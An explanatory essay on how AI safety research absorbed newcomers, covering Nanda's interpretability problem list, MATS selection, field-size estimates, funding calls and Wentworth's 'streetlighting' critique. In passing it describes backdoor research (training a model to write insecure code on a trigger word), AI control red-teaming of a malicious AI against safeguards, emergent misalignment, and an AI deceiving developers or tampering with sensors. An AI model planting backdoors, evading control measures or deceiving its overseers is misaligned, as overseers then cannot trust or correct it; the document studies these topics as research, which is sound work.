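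It also overstates uptake in some ways. Eight of the 28 entries give only a name, and nothing shows whether those people finished or even started. One explanation of how a network does addition counts towards two problems. In another row, someone seems to have pasted links to work on a different problem over the original question.

A link doesn't show that the list inspired the work, either. One entry lists a paper that only "may tackle" the problem, and another lists "related work". An acknowledgement thanking Nanda for the question would be better evidence, especially if the paper's first author were new to the field. The evidence would be stronger still if other researchers later used the result, because a newcomer can finish an exercise without becoming part of the field.

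Readers probably paid less attention to the later categories. Kunvar's tracker shows names beside 12 of its 339 problems, seven among the first 98 and five among the other 241. Kunvar signed up for five of the 12. The count of names leaves out work the tracker records only as a link, so it is a poor measure of total uptake, but the contrast between early and late problems suggests that few readers worked through the whole list.

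### Did the list make mechanistic interpretability popular?

In 2023, Lawrence Chan gave the abundance of concrete project ideas and introductory material, from Nanda, Callum McDougall and others, as a key reason why mechanistic interpretability had become so popular. He said that nothing similar existed for many other subfields, such as research on deceptive alignment, in which an AI system only pretends to share its developers' goals, and research on evaluating what AI systems can do.

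Chan knew the subfield well, having helped turn several interpretability projects into papers. But he wasn't an entirely independent judge of the list's influence, because Nanda had thanked him for feedback on it. Chan offered no figures and didn't try to separate the effect of the project ideas from that of the teaching material. *Unsolved Problems* already contained project ideas on honesty and hidden capabilities, so some other subfields did have lists, but they lacked one with small exercises, difficulty grades and instructions for beginners.

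Interpretability may also be popular because its experiments are cheap and give quick results. By contrast, a newcomer who wants to know whether a frontier AI system would deceive its developers may need access to an expensive model and months of work. The low cost of interpretability experiments may also explain why Nanda could write so many small problems. If so, no one could have written a list like his for every subfield.

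Nanda's tools probably also mattered. Before TransformerLens, a beginner would have had to write more of the code for looking inside a model. But tools and experiments that need little compute can't fully explain which problems people chose from the list. People signed up more often for the algorithmic tasks, even though a beginner often had to train a network first, whereas Nanda had prepared 12 small language models for immediate use. Tools may have attracted newcomers to interpretability in general, and clear problem statements may then have determined what they worked on.

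Mentoring is harder to rule out. Nanda answered questions in public and helped newcomers directly, though he warned readers that he had limited time. He didn't think his list could replace supervision. He wrote that good research is hard to learn, especially without a mentor, and suggested that readers ask PhD students and other junior researchers for help. People he supervised could get problems from him in conversation and wouldn't have needed to sign up in a spreadsheet, so we can't tell from its sign-ups how many newcomers entered the field that way.

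Publicity may have had an effect too. In a talk for a general audience, Nanda said he was partly advertising the list, and his main goal was to get people excited about the subject. Other parts of AI safety were much less visible. Chan complained that in 2022 the best way to understand a lot of the research was to have lunch at Constellation, a research centre in Berkeley. Newcomers living elsewhere couldn't join those conversations, though they could read Nanda's posts.

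A similar list for another subfield, without extra mentors or tools, would test Chan's claim. Chan said he would start with either getting AI systems to reveal what they know or making them reliable in situations where a single failure would be disastrous. He planned to do research in the area at the same time, so the effect of the list would have been hard to separate from the effect of adding an active researcher.

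### How quickly do lists go out of date?

In July 2024, Nanda added a note to the introduction of his list saying that it was fairly out of date and that he no longer recommended it as a reliable source of problems worth working on. He noted, for example, that it didn't mention sparse autoencoders, the networks used for sparse dictionary learning. He hoped to write a new version one day if he had time.

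The list had lasted 19 months. Most of the problems in Bailey's spreadsheet still have no entry, so newcomers hadn't run out of them, but researchers had moved on to other questions. A beginner who solved one of the remaining problems might have learned a lot without producing anything other researchers needed. A count of unsolved problems therefore overstates how much useful work is available.

Some of Nanda's supporting material went out of date even sooner. In his talk for a general audience, he told listeners to look at a new OpenAI tool instead of Neuroscope because it was better.

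Newcomers can't easily see that a list is out of date. Bailey's introduction to the spreadsheet doesn't include the warning in Nanda's note, and at least five people signed up after that note, the last in May 2025. Some may have only wanted to practise, and the old problems are still suitable for that. But anyone who hoped to contribute to current research could have spent weeks on a question that Nanda no longer thought worth asking.

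Broader lists stay useful longer. *Concrete Problems* was five years old when *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* called it a landmark, and researchers can study reward hacking, one of its problems, with whatever AI systems are current. A question about one neuron in one small model loses its value much faster when better methods appear. List writers therefore face a trade-off, because the details that let a beginner start right away also make a problem go out of date sooner.

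MIRI's agenda also changed after 19 months. In July 2016, MIRI announced that it would split its time about equally between the old agenda and a new one about advanced machine learning systems. The old problems were still open, but an outsider who wanted to work on what MIRI considered most important now had to read two lists.

Sharkey and colleagues, who came from AI companies, universities and nonprofits, wrote their 2025 review of the field's open problems for researchers, so it didn't replace Nanda's earlier list. Nanda had written for people who might never have done any research, and had broken the subject into exercises that could take a few days. A PhD student with a supervisor could use the review to choose a direction, but a beginner working alone would probably need someone to turn that direction into a first project.

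The same few people tend to write these lists. John Schulman and Jacob Steinhardt co-wrote both *Concrete Problems* and *Unsolved Problems*. Stephen Casper, Arthur Conmy and Lee Sharkey gave Nanda feedback on his list and later helped write the review. Volunteers such as Bailey and Kunvar can record who is working on a problem and whether anyone has finished it, but deciding that a problem is no longer worth solving, or replacing it with a better one, requires knowing the current research well.

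Updating an old list might not take a researcher very long. If Nanda spent 15 minutes on each of the 339 problems in Kunvar's tracker, he would need about 85 hours, a little more than a mentor spent supervising two juniors in the earlier invented example. He would also have to write new problems about sparse autoencoders and whatever came after them.

In 2025, Nanda recommended existing papers to beginners as a starting point. Papers are a good substitute for a list in some ways, because researchers keep publishing new ones and often end them with unanswered questions. One of the problems on Nanda's own list was to pick an open problem from the end of a paper. But a beginner who does this has to judge which questions are important and how long they will take, and Nanda's grades and advice had done some of that for them.

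## Did experimental agendas let the field take in more people?

Technical AI safety roughly doubled in size between 2022 and 2025, and most of its researchers now do experiments. Agent foundations shrank over the same period. We would expect this if newcomers had lacked well-posed problems, because experiments on existing AI models supply many such problems. But money, public attention and demand from governments also grew, and non-technical work on AI safety, which involves few experiments, seems to have grown even faster.

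### Why would experiments give work to more people?

One project that Open Philanthropy (2025) suggested in its guide to research areas shows the advantages. Hubinger and colleagues had found that adversarial training, which means searching for inputs that make a model misbehave and training it not to, failed to remove backdoors and sometimes made them worse. Open Philanthropy asked whether repeating the experiment would give the same result, and how much the result depended on small details of the experiment.

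A junior researcher could start by training a freely available model to write insecure code whenever a certain word appears. They could then apply adversarial training and count how often the word still triggers insecure code. The count gives quick feedback, and most of the work is ordinary machine learning engineering, which people learn at universities and software companies. Several people can also share the work, with one changing the model, another the trigger and a third the length of training. Unlike two people dividing up work on a definition of agency, they don't have to agree on what a goal is before they begin.

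The result is also easy to publish, since reviewers at machine learning conferences know how to judge this kind of experiment. A published paper helps its author get a job or a PhD place, even outside AI safety. People working on agent foundations had no such fallback, as Chris Leong had complained.

Experiments can also raise new problems to replace the ones they solve. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) describes emergent misalignment, the finding that training a language model on one narrow antisocial task can make it deceptive or extremist in general. The finding raised questions that different people could pursue separately, such as what changes inside the network and how to prevent the effect. Arb Research called emergent misalignment a new agenda that had quickly led to a stream of exciting work.

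Engineering skills only partly carry over to this research. In summer 2026, MATS scored applicants for empirical research on research skills (50 per cent), technical ability (35 per cent) and soft skills (15 per cent), according to its *How many applicants made it to each stage?* (2026). Machine learning and software engineering made up four fifths of the technical part. But MATS cut the research part by 40 per cent if an applicant's experience was far from the projects they had applied for.

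The skills mentors wanted also varied by subject. In a wider analysis of its selection process, MATS (2026) found that mentors in control and oversight favoured software engineering and soft skills, while those in interpretability favoured mathematics and research skills. (AI control is research on getting useful work from an AI system safely even if it is trying to sabotage its operators.) Across three cohorts, scores on a standard coding test predicted who got a place but not how mentors later rated them. One reason may be that nearly everyone admitted could already code well enough.

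### What did REMIX try to do?

In the winter of 2022–23, the nonprofit Redwood Research ran a month-long programme called REMIX to see whether a larger group could do interpretability research in parallel. Each participant tried to explain how a language model produced a particular behaviour. Redwood argued that newcomers could contribute because controlled experiments on neural networks are relatively easy and researchers knew little about the structures inside them. It wrote that researchers had explained almost no interesting behaviour of any model, even models that were tiny by the standards of the time.

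Redwood had previously doubted that many people could do this research at once, because the field had no clear standard of evidence for a proposed explanation, and it expected unreliable results. It therefore blamed its earlier difficulty at least partly on problems that weren't yet well-posed, although the programme also gave it a chance to practise managing a large group.

Its answer was a method called causal scrubbing, which turns an explanation into a set of automatic tests. Suppose a model reads "John and Mary went to the shop, and John gave a bottle of milk to" and correctly continues with "Mary". A participant claims that a few parts of the network choose the name and that the rest don't matter. To test this, the participant replaces the activity of the supposedly irrelevant parts with their activity on other sentences. If the model stops choosing "Mary", the explanation is wrong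 or incomplete. If it still chooses "Mary", the explanation has passed this test, but the method can never confirm that an explanation is right.

Even so, Redwood expected the tests to make reviewing everyone's work much more efficient. In the earlier model, this would reduce the hours of help that each junior needs. Redwood had also built software for running complicated experiments quickly, and its previous studies gave participants examples to copy.

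One of those studies also showed why beginners might need help. Redwood's researchers identified the parts of a small language model that seemed mainly responsible for choosing the right name in such sentences. When they removed the influence of those parts, the model still did surprisingly well, because other parts changed their behaviour to compensate. The researchers didn't know why the other parts did this and suggested the question for future work. A beginner who ran the same experiment might have concluded that the original explanation was wrong.

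REMIX was a weaker test of the missing-problems explanation than it looks, because participants received problems, tools and contact with experienced researchers all at once, and a good result could have come from any of them. Redwood's description of the programme gives reasons for expecting useful research, but not how many explanations passed the tests or how many participants stayed in the field. A count of participants still doing interpretability a year later, without Redwood's help, would be much better evidence of whether the field had taken them in.

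Redwood thought it might hire people who did valuable work on REMIX, but its research later moved to other subjects, and by 2025 it was best known for work on AI control and on models that pretend to share their developers' goals. A participant who wanted a career in interpretability would probably have had to find it elsewhere. Redwood hoped that interpretability research would eventually let people tell a helpful model from one that was deceiving them, but critics have questioned this purpose. One of the critiques that Arb Research lists is titled *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*.

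### How fast did the field grow?

Leopold Aschenbrenner estimated in 2023 that the world had about 300 alignment researchers. Stephen McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* estimates that technical AI safety had about 300 full-time equivalents in 2022 and about 600 in 2025. The 2022 figure matches Aschenbrenner's, so the two estimates may not be independent. McAleese found organisations by searching the web and using an AI research tool, then estimated the size of each one's staff from its website.

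Adding up the active organisations in his list gives the following breakdown.

| Main area of the organisation | Full-time equivalents, 2025 |
|---|---|
| Mixed technical research, mostly empirical | 190 |
| Interpretability | 122 |
| Evaluations of AI systems | 100 |
| Safety of large language models | 82 |
| Safety of reinforcement learning | 29 |
| AI security | 21 |
| AI control | 11 |
| Agent foundations | 8 |
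| Other areas | 41 |
| Total | 604 |

More than four fifths of these people worked at organisations in the four largest categories, where the work is mainly experimental. But the categories are rough. McAleese counted all 40 of Anthropic's safety staff under interpretability, although Anthropic also has teams working on evaluations, AI control and other subjects. He put Google DeepMind's interpretability researchers in the mixed category, along with MATS, which mainly trains other people.

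McAleese fitted a curve to the data and found that technical staff had grown by 21 per cent a year and the number of organisations by 24 per cent. Growth was slow until about 2020 and then much faster. But his list has only one staff figure for each organisation, so the curve is better evidence of when organisations appeared than of when they hired people.

A commenter who worked at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a university research group, thought the total was much too low. McAleese had counted staff at AI safety organisations, which leaves out academics who work on the subject without using the label. The commenter also said that the count omitted many Chinese groups and that the centre had about 18 technical researchers, not the ten McAleese had listed. McAleese agreed that his number was only a proxy for the size of the field.

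The choice of definition matters even more at AI companies. Arb Research estimated that more than 500 people there work "in some sense" on what it calls iterative alignment, adjusting a model's behaviour by training it on feedback about its output. Counting all of them could nearly double the field. Many would probably have had similar jobs anyway, because even a company unconcerned about extinction needs its chatbot to follow instructions.

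### Why did interpretability outgrow agent foundations?

McAleese counted 122 people in interpretability in 2025, about 15 times the eight in agent foundations. Of the 122, 57 worked at organisations founded in 2024. The agent foundations count no longer included MIRI, which had been by far the largest employer in that area, because McAleese now listed it as an advocacy group with five staff. The eight people counted worked at three organisations, five of them at Dovetail.

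Agent foundations had an early start. McAleese dates MIRI to 2000, and MIRI published its research agenda in 2014, when the field had few other employers. It also had interested newcomers. In summer 2026, 687 MATS applicants chose the theory track and 1,683 chose the empirical track. Theory at MATS covers more than agent foundations, and applicants could choose several tracks, but the figures suggest that many people would at least consider this sort of work.

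Mentors were also willing to take some of the theory applicants. They ranked about a third of those who reached the last stage of selection, and less than a quarter of the empirical applicants who did. Yet only 36 of the 75 ranked theory applicants received an offer, compared with 107 of the 147 empirical ones. Theory may therefore have had fewer places for each acceptable candidate, but this evidence is weak because applicants who chose both tracks appear in both sets of figures, and their offers may have been for empirical projects.

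Interpretability researchers work on a wide range of approaches. In its review, Arb Research estimates that 100 to 200 people work on reverse engineering, which tries to find the algorithm a network has learned. It estimates that 50 to 100 work on sparse coding, the approach behind the "features" that many researchers studied after 2023, and 50 to 100 on finding and monitoring concepts inside a model. Some researchers and papers appear in several categories, so adding the estimates would count them more than once.

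For 2025, the review lists 44 papers or posts on sparse coding and 33 on reverse engineering. Many of the sparse coding papers have narrow subjects that a small team could finish, such as whether two runs of the method on the same data find the same features. Other papers compare versions of the method or test it on images instead of text.

Agent foundations and related theoretical agendas, as Arb Research describes them, start with more basic questions. One agenda, closely associated with John Wentworth, needs a theory of how any system forms concepts and how one system's concepts translate into another's. Another tries to build a mathematical theory of intelligent agents that covers both humans and AI systems. The review names five researchers for the first and three for the second, although it lists only "some names" for any agenda. A newcomer would have trouble working alone on part of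 such a theory because the parts depend on definitions that nobody has settled.

The review probably understates the amount of theoretical work. Arb Research spent only about two hours on each entry, used only public information and focused on papers and blog posts. It warned that, despite trying to include illegible work, it had mostly captured "legible work on legible problems", meaning things people can already write a paper about. It could easily have missed someone who spent 2025 working on a definition and published nothing.

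McAleese's count doesn't depend on publications, but he counted organisations, so he may have missed independent researchers, who seem common in agent foundations. Even if he missed four of every five people in agent foundations, the total would be only 40, a third of the number in interpretability. So the difference in size is probably real, whatever its cause.

### What happened when funders offered problems with money?

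*A Call for AI Safety Research*, published by Open Philanthropy in early 2025, was close to a list of open problems with funding attached. It requested proposals in 21 research areas. Open Philanthropy expected to spend about $40 million over five months, or substantially more if the applications were good enough, with grants typically ranging from $50,000 to $5 million. Applicants began with a 300-word outline, and Open Philanthropy welcomed people who had "barely thought about" the topics.

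Some of the problems were very well posed, such as unlearning, which means making a model forget dangerous knowledge, for example about virology. To test a method, attackers receive the model's parameters and some of the facts it has supposedly forgotten, and they may retrain the model on those facts however they like. If the model then does better on other forgotten facts, which the attackers never had, the knowledge was still there. Anyone can use this test to compare two methods, and existing methods had failed it badly.

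Proposals on AI control had similar rules. Each needed realistic tasks in which a malicious AI could do harm, a "blue team" that designs safeguards and a "red team" that tries to get the AI past them. Open Philanthropy let applicants decide what counts as a win, so they still had to define part of the problem. For people who wanted more direction, it suggested testing how well human auditing works or repeating an existing control study in a more realistic setting.

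Open Philanthropy marked eight of the 21 areas as favourites, and nearly all of them needed experiments. It warned that it would set a high bar for three others: more transparent kinds of AI model, conceptual work on the risks of powerful AI, and entirely new plans for aligning superintelligent systems. It also admitted that its choice of areas leaned towards subjects its grant evaluators knew well. A newcomer with a conceptual idea would therefore have found it harder to get money, even if the idea was good.

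The call offered little to beginners who needed teaching. It paid for projects, computing, new university labs and new organisations, and it directed people who wanted help with a career change to a separate programme. Total spending doesn't show how many newcomers used the list. MATS's *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety* describes a placement with the same funder under its new name and puts the technical team's 2025 grants at more than $150 million, but that figure includes grants made outside the call. To judge how well the list worked, we would need the number of proposals in each area and the number of successful applicants who had never worked on AI safety.

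Better figures exist for the Alignment Project, an international fund that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, launched in July 2025. The two priority questions in the institute's listing on the government's grants website, *The Alignment Project*, were how to prevent AI systems from carrying out dangerous actions even if they attempt them, and how to design systems that don't attempt them. These questions describe a subject more than a problem, so an applicant would have to turn them into a project.

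The UK AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. The institute shortlisted 101, helped those applicants improve their plans and funded 60, at most 7.5 per cent of all applications. The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* (2026) reports that the winners came from eight countries. By then the fund had grown from £15 million to £27 million, about £450,000 per project.

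The projects the institute chose as examples brought in established researchers, who would apply methods they already had to alignment. Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT planned to use the economics of incentives and information to study how people could control AI systems, including how giving an AI a memory, or making it forget, changes its behaviour. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli of Stanford planned to test a training method whose results follow a known probability distribution, hoping to make AI training more predictable.

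Bergemann and Morris's project is mostly theoretical, so experiments aren't the only way to bring people into the field. An economist who works on incentives knows how to write down a model, what a theorem should look like and which colleagues can check it. Agent foundations has no such shared methods. So the more important advantage of experiments may be that they come with methods and standards from machine learning. Parts of economics or mathematics could provide the same for theory.

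But these are senior academics who could pose their own problems, so their example shows little about what a recent graduate would do with the same two questions. The UK AI Security Institute also offered grantees an alignment expert to discuss ideas with throughout the project, so even professors may have benefited from something like a mentor. The institute initially promised another round in summer 2026, but later wrote on the fund's website, *The Alignment Project*, that a similar programme was unlikely that year, although it expected to run other academic grants.

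### Could money and attention explain the growth instead?

AI safety could grow without a supply of experiments, as its non-technical side did. Policy and advocacy groups shared in the new money and attention but mostly don't run experiments. McAleese estimated that non-technical AI safety grew from 100 people in 2022 to 500 in 2025. Part of the increase probably comes from a more complete list, since his fitted growth rate of about 30 per cent a year would have produced only about 220 people. But even 30 per cent is faster than the 21 per cent he found for technical work.

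Publicity doesn't explain all of the growth either. McAleese found that non-technical growth sped up around 2023, soon after ChatGPT's release made AI a subject of public debate. Technical growth had already sped up by about 2020. Anthropic, Redwood and the Alignment Research Center all started in 2021, when few people outside the field were worried about AI. By then researchers could experiment on language models such as GPT-2 and GPT-3.

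The success of experimental research is hard to separate from better access to models, because the experiments need models to study. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* proposed clear experiments in 2016, but many of them took place in toy environments. A researcher in 2025 could download a capable language model or pay a company to use a better one, and Open Philanthropy offered grants for that. Good models let people test old worries, such as an AI deceiving its developers, so in a sense AI companies supplied well-posed problems as a by-product of their work.

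Governments also helped the field grow. All 100 people whom McAleese counted under evaluations worked at organisations founded in 2023, half of them at the UK AI Security Institute. A government that wants to know whether a model can help people hack into computers gives researchers both a salary and a fairly specific question. The growth of evaluations therefore fits the explanation that newcomers lacked good problems, but it also resembles the growth of AI governance, where demand from policymakers came before researchers had settled the larger questions.

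Company hiring accounts for less of the growth in McAleese's count. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta employed 90 of his 604 people. If the count also included the hundreds who adjust commercial models, company hiring might be the main cause of its growth.

Unequal funding is the most serious problem with comparing interpretability and agent foundations. Open Philanthropy, one of the largest funders, preferred experiments and told conceptual researchers to expect a high bar. Theory might have grown faster with equal funding. But Open Philanthropy may have preferred experiments because it could find and judge good ones more easily. If so, the shortage of well-posed problems in theory contributed to its lack of funding.

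A fairer comparison may soon be possible. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) announced an initial $10 million grant to help Jacob Tsimerman, a Fields Medalist, establish an institute that encourages top mathematicians to work on AI safety. If these mathematicians soon produce results that others can build on, theory probably lacked money or contact with the right people. If they spend years looking for a good question, the case that theory lacked good problems will look stronger.

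### Do the people the field trains find lasting work?

MATS places about 120 fellows with about 100 mentors in each cohort. In its advertisement for the autumn 2026 programme, MATS (2026) reported 527 alumni and said 80 per cent of those who finished before 2025 were working in AI safety or security. One in ten had co-founded an AI safety start-up. If these figures are right, most of its earlier fellows kept finding work after their mentors stopped supervising them.

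MATS also reports more than 200 publications with over 12,300 citations, which suggests that other researchers read at least some of the work. But MATS selects fellows so strictly that many might have succeeded without it, and it published these figures to attract applicants.

MATS (2026) also surveyed its alumni in 2025 and received 123 replies. The survey is weak evidence about jobs, because successful people were more likely to answer and the written summary of their employment doesn't match the accompanying table. It is more useful on what alumni thought they had gained, which was most often better research or technical skills (32 people), a stronger CV (30), professional connections (24) and a reference from a mentor (21). The list doesn't show whether a good problem mattered, because a fellow who got one might have described the benefit as improved skills.

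MATS alone has almost as many alumni as McAleese counted in the whole technical field a year earlier. His total may be too low, because some alumni work in policy or at companies he covered only partly. MATS and similar programmes may also have trained a large share of the people he counted.

Training has grown much faster than employment. About 600 people worked in technical AI safety in 2025, and annual growth of 21 per cent would add about 125 in a year. MATS made 126 offers for its summer 2026 cohort alone. The organisers of the new residency for generalists expected research fellowships to train 2,000 to 2,500 people in 2026, which is 16 to 20 times as many as the field would add at that rate.

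The true ratio is probably smaller, because some people do more than one fellowship, some replace researchers who leave, and others go to universities or government offices that McAleese didn't count. Employment may also have grown faster than before, since funding rose so much in 2026. But unless his figures are wrong by a very large factor, most people who finish a fellowship in 2026 can't move into new technical jobs at AI safety organisations.

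A few programmes try to help fellows continue as independent researchers. MATS (2026) is involved in a residency that gives people blocks of research time, but which accepts no more than 30 people a year. If the field had plenty of research problems and money, we might expect many more fellows to continue independently. To do that, they need someone to judge their work and pay for it.

### What do the rejections show?

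MATS received 2,203 applications for summer 2026 and offered places to 5.7 per cent of them. The stages of selection give some idea of why the others failed:

- An AI model screened out 212 people who clearly didn't meet a minimum standard.
- MATS then removed 1,187 on the basis of their scores, mainly to leave a number that mentors could review.
- Mentors reviewed the remaining 804, invited 519 to a test or interview, and ranked 189.
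- Of these, 126 received offers and 63 went on a waiting list.

The 63 applicants on the waiting list, at least, were good enough for a mentor to rank. They lacked a place with a mentor rather than a problem to work on, since applicants to MATS choose from projects or research directions that mentors already have. The programme has almost as many mentors as fellows, so each fellow gets far more supervision than a field short of mentors could give everyone who wants it.

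It is harder to say how many of the other 2,000 could have done useful research. Mentors tested or interviewed 330 people and chose not to rank them, which suggests that they saw differences in ability or fit. The 1,187 eliminated earlier never reached a mentor. Information from applications explained only 8 to 34 per cent of the variation in how mentors rated fellows in three earlier cohorts, so MATS probably turned away some people who would have done well. But those figures come only from people it admitted, and application scores may identify very weak applicants better than they rank strong ones.

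Applicants to the Alignment Project had to bring their own problem. Nearly 90 per cent failed the first assessment, which covered relevance, feasibility, originality, practical value and the abilities of the team. Most shortlisted applicants then received funding. Many of those who failed early may have wanted to work on alignment but not found a well-posed problem, though the institute didn't publish its reasons. A shortage of problems could keep people out of programmes like this one even when MATS's mentors have more projects than places.

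Lack of money no longer seems to be the main reason for rejection. Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and the growth of the field in 2024, then $351 million in 2025, and expected to commit more than $1 billion in 2026. It said there were "more promising projects than there are people to work on them" and that its own work was limited mainly by a shortage of staff. Smaller funders have the same difficulty. FAR.AI explains on its *Grantmaking* page that it considers only researchers nominated by experts, because it can't evaluate more, so a newcomer whom no expert knows can't apply.

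*AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a Coefficient Giving recruitment post from May 2026, gave one reason why the field can have money and still reject applicants. The funder had identified dozens of projects that it wanted someone to start, including new independent auditors of AI companies and better tools for monitoring how AI systems reason. It hadn't received good applications for many of them, so it was looking for founders itself. This takes far more staff time per dollar than choosing among proposals, and the funder had closed one of its open calls to free up that time. The unfilled projects are evidence against a general shortage of things to do, but they need people who can lead an organisation, and a recent graduate with a fellowship usually can't.

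One commenter on the post was tired of hearing that the field desperately needed people and then watching thousands of clever applicants fail. The funder replied that it had hired several grantmakers straight from university and that they had done well, but that it could take on only so many people that early in their careers before it needed more experienced managers to supervise them.

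## Did making problems tractable draw newcomers to the wrong ones?

Experiments gave hundreds of newcomers something to work on, but that only helps if the work matters, and John Wentworth thinks most of it doesn't. In 2022 he had apparently blamed the difficulty of entering agent foundations on its lack of shared concepts. In *The Field of AI Alignment*, Wentworth (2024) wrote that he had hoped alignment researchers would settle on a paradigm and then progress much faster, but by December 2024 he considered that hope "basically dead". He thought researchers had begun to form paradigms, but mostly around problems they found easy rather than problems that might decide whether humanity survives.

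Wentworth called this streetlighting, after the story of a drunk man who loses his keys in a park but looks for them under a streetlight because he can see there. He took it as given that most alignment researchers do the same, and tried to explain how that could have come about. He said that proving it would mean answering everyone's defence of their own work, which would take hundreds of pages.

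His main explanation concerns who stays in the field. He imagines two computer science graduates, Alice and Bob, who each join a training programme such as MATS or get a short grant. Alice chooses eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting an AI system to report what it knows when people can't check the answer. For example, an AI guarding a building might know that a thief has put a photograph in front of the camera, while the owners see what looks like an empty room. Bob chooses debate, a method in which two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question. This is meant to help a human judge find an answer that the judge couldn't have found alone.

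After a few months, Alice understands much better why her problem is hard. She also sees, correctly, that she is getting nowhere, so she moves to technical work on AI governance. In other versions of the story, she carries on until she burns out, or her funders notice that she has produced nothing and stop paying her. Bob has small but visible results. He feels he is making progress and his funders can see it, so he stays, though nobody can easily measure whether his work makes human survival more likely.

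To illustrate how strong this effect could be, suppose 100 newcomers split evenly between hard and easy problems. If 10 per cent of those on hard problems and 80 per cent of those on easy ones are still working a year later, five people remain on hard problems and 40 on easy ones. This could happen even if none of them preferred easy problems at the start or thought they mattered more.

The field would fill up with people like Bob even if his problem were the right one to work on. Wentworth acknowledged that, under this model, the easy problems might well be the ones researchers should focus on. The model therefore explains why a field would lean towards easy problems, but not why that would be a mistake.

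Alice leaves because she can't find a way to start, which is close to the missing-problems explanation. Wentworth adds the case of Bob, whose employment doesn't mean the field has absorbed him if his work is useless.

Several commenters on the post recognised the pattern. One had met between 100 and 200 people in AI safety over about two years and thought the vast majority were doing tractable, legible or comfortable things. Another had spent months at a time on the hard version of the problem, alone and unfunded, and had burned out each time. A third thought nearly all junior researchers have reasons to keep producing papers for longer than they should. This commenter would have stopped sooner without short grants that required visible progress. People who agree with a post are more likely to comment with stories like these, but the last one describes a cause that funders could change.

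Wentworth also applied his model to AI companies. In his example, a chief executive who wants to build advanced AI meets two safety thinkers, one of whom believes that alignment is very hard and incompatible with a race. The executive adopts the other's views, or an even more race-friendly version of them. A newcomer whom the company later hires would probably work within that approach, whichever thinker they would have agreed with.

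### Do important problems get less support?

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who has done research at MIRI, makes a related argument in a guide for people who want to work on the hardest parts of alignment. He writes that the most important technical problems tend to be illegible, so people who choose them are less likely to get funding, research jobs, mentors or collaborators. He says these problems are also much harder. One example he gives is what values are, a question he thinks almost nobody has seriously investigated.

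Alice leaves because she can see that she is stuck. Benson-Tilsen's argument implies that someone working on an illegible problem may also have to leave, even while making progress, because nobody else can see that progress.

Benson-Tilsen has suggested to about ten people that they take an ordinary job or a university place, spend five hours a week thinking about alignment from scratch, and do more if it goes well. He doesn't know whether this has worked for any of them. He guesses that people who take a job in AI safety usually adopt their employer's opinions instead. Another option is to pay newcomers to do independent research for one to four years, which he admits is expensive. One reader replied that the ability to do this kind of research is hard to recognize, perhaps even for the person who has it, so a funder would struggle to know whom to pay. Benson-Tilsen agreed and said he had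 no clear answer.

An illegible problem may still be unimportant, and so may one studied without experiments. Benson-Tilsen warns that people who only discuss "nice, empirical, mathematical things" will also be searching where it is easiest to look. Theorems can be easy to publish for the same reasons as experiments, and a newcomer with a mathematics degree may choose to work on them because they are familiar.

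### Why might someone turn away from a hard problem?

Wentworth didn't think selection explained everything, because he saw individual newcomers drift towards easy problems too. In his example, Carol is also interested in eliciting latent knowledge. She notices that an AI might tamper with the sensors people use to check on it. People might then never find out that something had gone wrong, so they couldn't correct the system by trial and error. She wonders whether anyone could solve the problem without trusting the sensors at all, but she sees no way to begin and within seconds goes back to something easier.

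According to Wentworth, she justifies her choice of problem afterwards. She may add an assumption that makes the problem easier and insist that the problem is impossible without it. She may say that a partial solution is still useful, or that today's AI systems will help solve the harder problem later. Most often, he thinks, she doesn't ask whether her work helps align a superintelligent AI, because the people around her treat the work as useful.

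Wentworth's evidence for this is thin. He mentions a workshop where people tried to solve levels of the puzzle game Baba Is You on the first attempt, and apparently kept adding assumptions they wrongly thought they needed. But every level of the game has a solution, whereas nobody knows whether alignment without reliable sensors has one, so Carol's assumption may be correct. Wentworth also says that anyone who loses one excuse will find another. That makes his account very hard to test, because a researcher with a good reason for choosing an easier problem would look the same as one making excuses.

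He mainly blamed recruitment. He thought student groups connected with effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources, had brought in fairly typical science and engineering undergraduates who didn't know enough to find a way into the hard problems. In his view, people at roughly the level of a postdoctoral physicist often could, because they had learned many mathematical tools to try on a new subject. He had tried training people himself and concluded that nothing could replace years of technical study.

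A commenter with figures from MATS disputed this account of recruitment. Only about 20 per cent of participants in its last four or so programmes were undergraduates, and about half of those accepted were working professionals. Student groups brought in fewer applicants than personal recommendations, posts on X, online courses or either of two websites. These figures don't quite settle the matter, since someone could discover the subject in a student group and apply to MATS several years later.

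If Wentworth is right that few people could have made progress on the hard problems, easy problems did less harm than his argument suggests. The hard problems would have lost only those few people, along with some money and attention. Wentworth does worry about those few. He wanted physicists who entered alignment to form a mostly separate community, so that the existing one wouldn't influence their choice of problems.

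A physics doctoral student who replied to the post seemed exactly the kind of recruit he wanted. The student expected AI to kill everyone, was used to taking on projects without enough background, and would happily have worked for little money under someone with large theoretical ambitions. But the student had no research ideas and thought some might come from working with somebody for a while. The student's only lead was MATS, which they feared would mean streetlighting.

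Some people advised the student to apply anyway, meet other researchers and drop the project afterwards if it seemed useless. Others thought the programme would use up the student's energy and create pressure to work on whatever was popular. Someone from the MATS side defended its mentoring but agreed that new researchers shouldn't have to write competitive grant applications so early. They hoped to fund some of them for one or two years instead. So this student had the ability Wentworth was looking for, but still needed a problem and someone to work with.

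### Which problems are the hard and important ones?

Wentworth wrote that Bob had made no progress on any problem likely to decide whether alignment succeeds. One commenter called this massively overconfident. Theorists had shown that debate and particular approaches to eliciting latent knowledge could fail in the worst case, but they hadn't proved that no combination of imperfect methods would work. The commenter thought people often declare trial and error impossible when they have merely stopped at the first obstacle. If that is right, Alice may have given up too early and Bob may have been doing useful work.

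Theorists also disagree about what the hard parts are. Another commenter noted that the lists of core problems Wentworth linked to were all different. The commenter added that Paul Christiano, who worked on debate and eliciting latent knowledge, had published 27 disagreements with Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's best-known researcher. Most people's view of the problem must therefore be wrong in some way. The commenter guessed that persisting with a doomed or irrelevant project had done as much damage as streetlighting. A programme that helped more people like Alice to persist could increase that damage.

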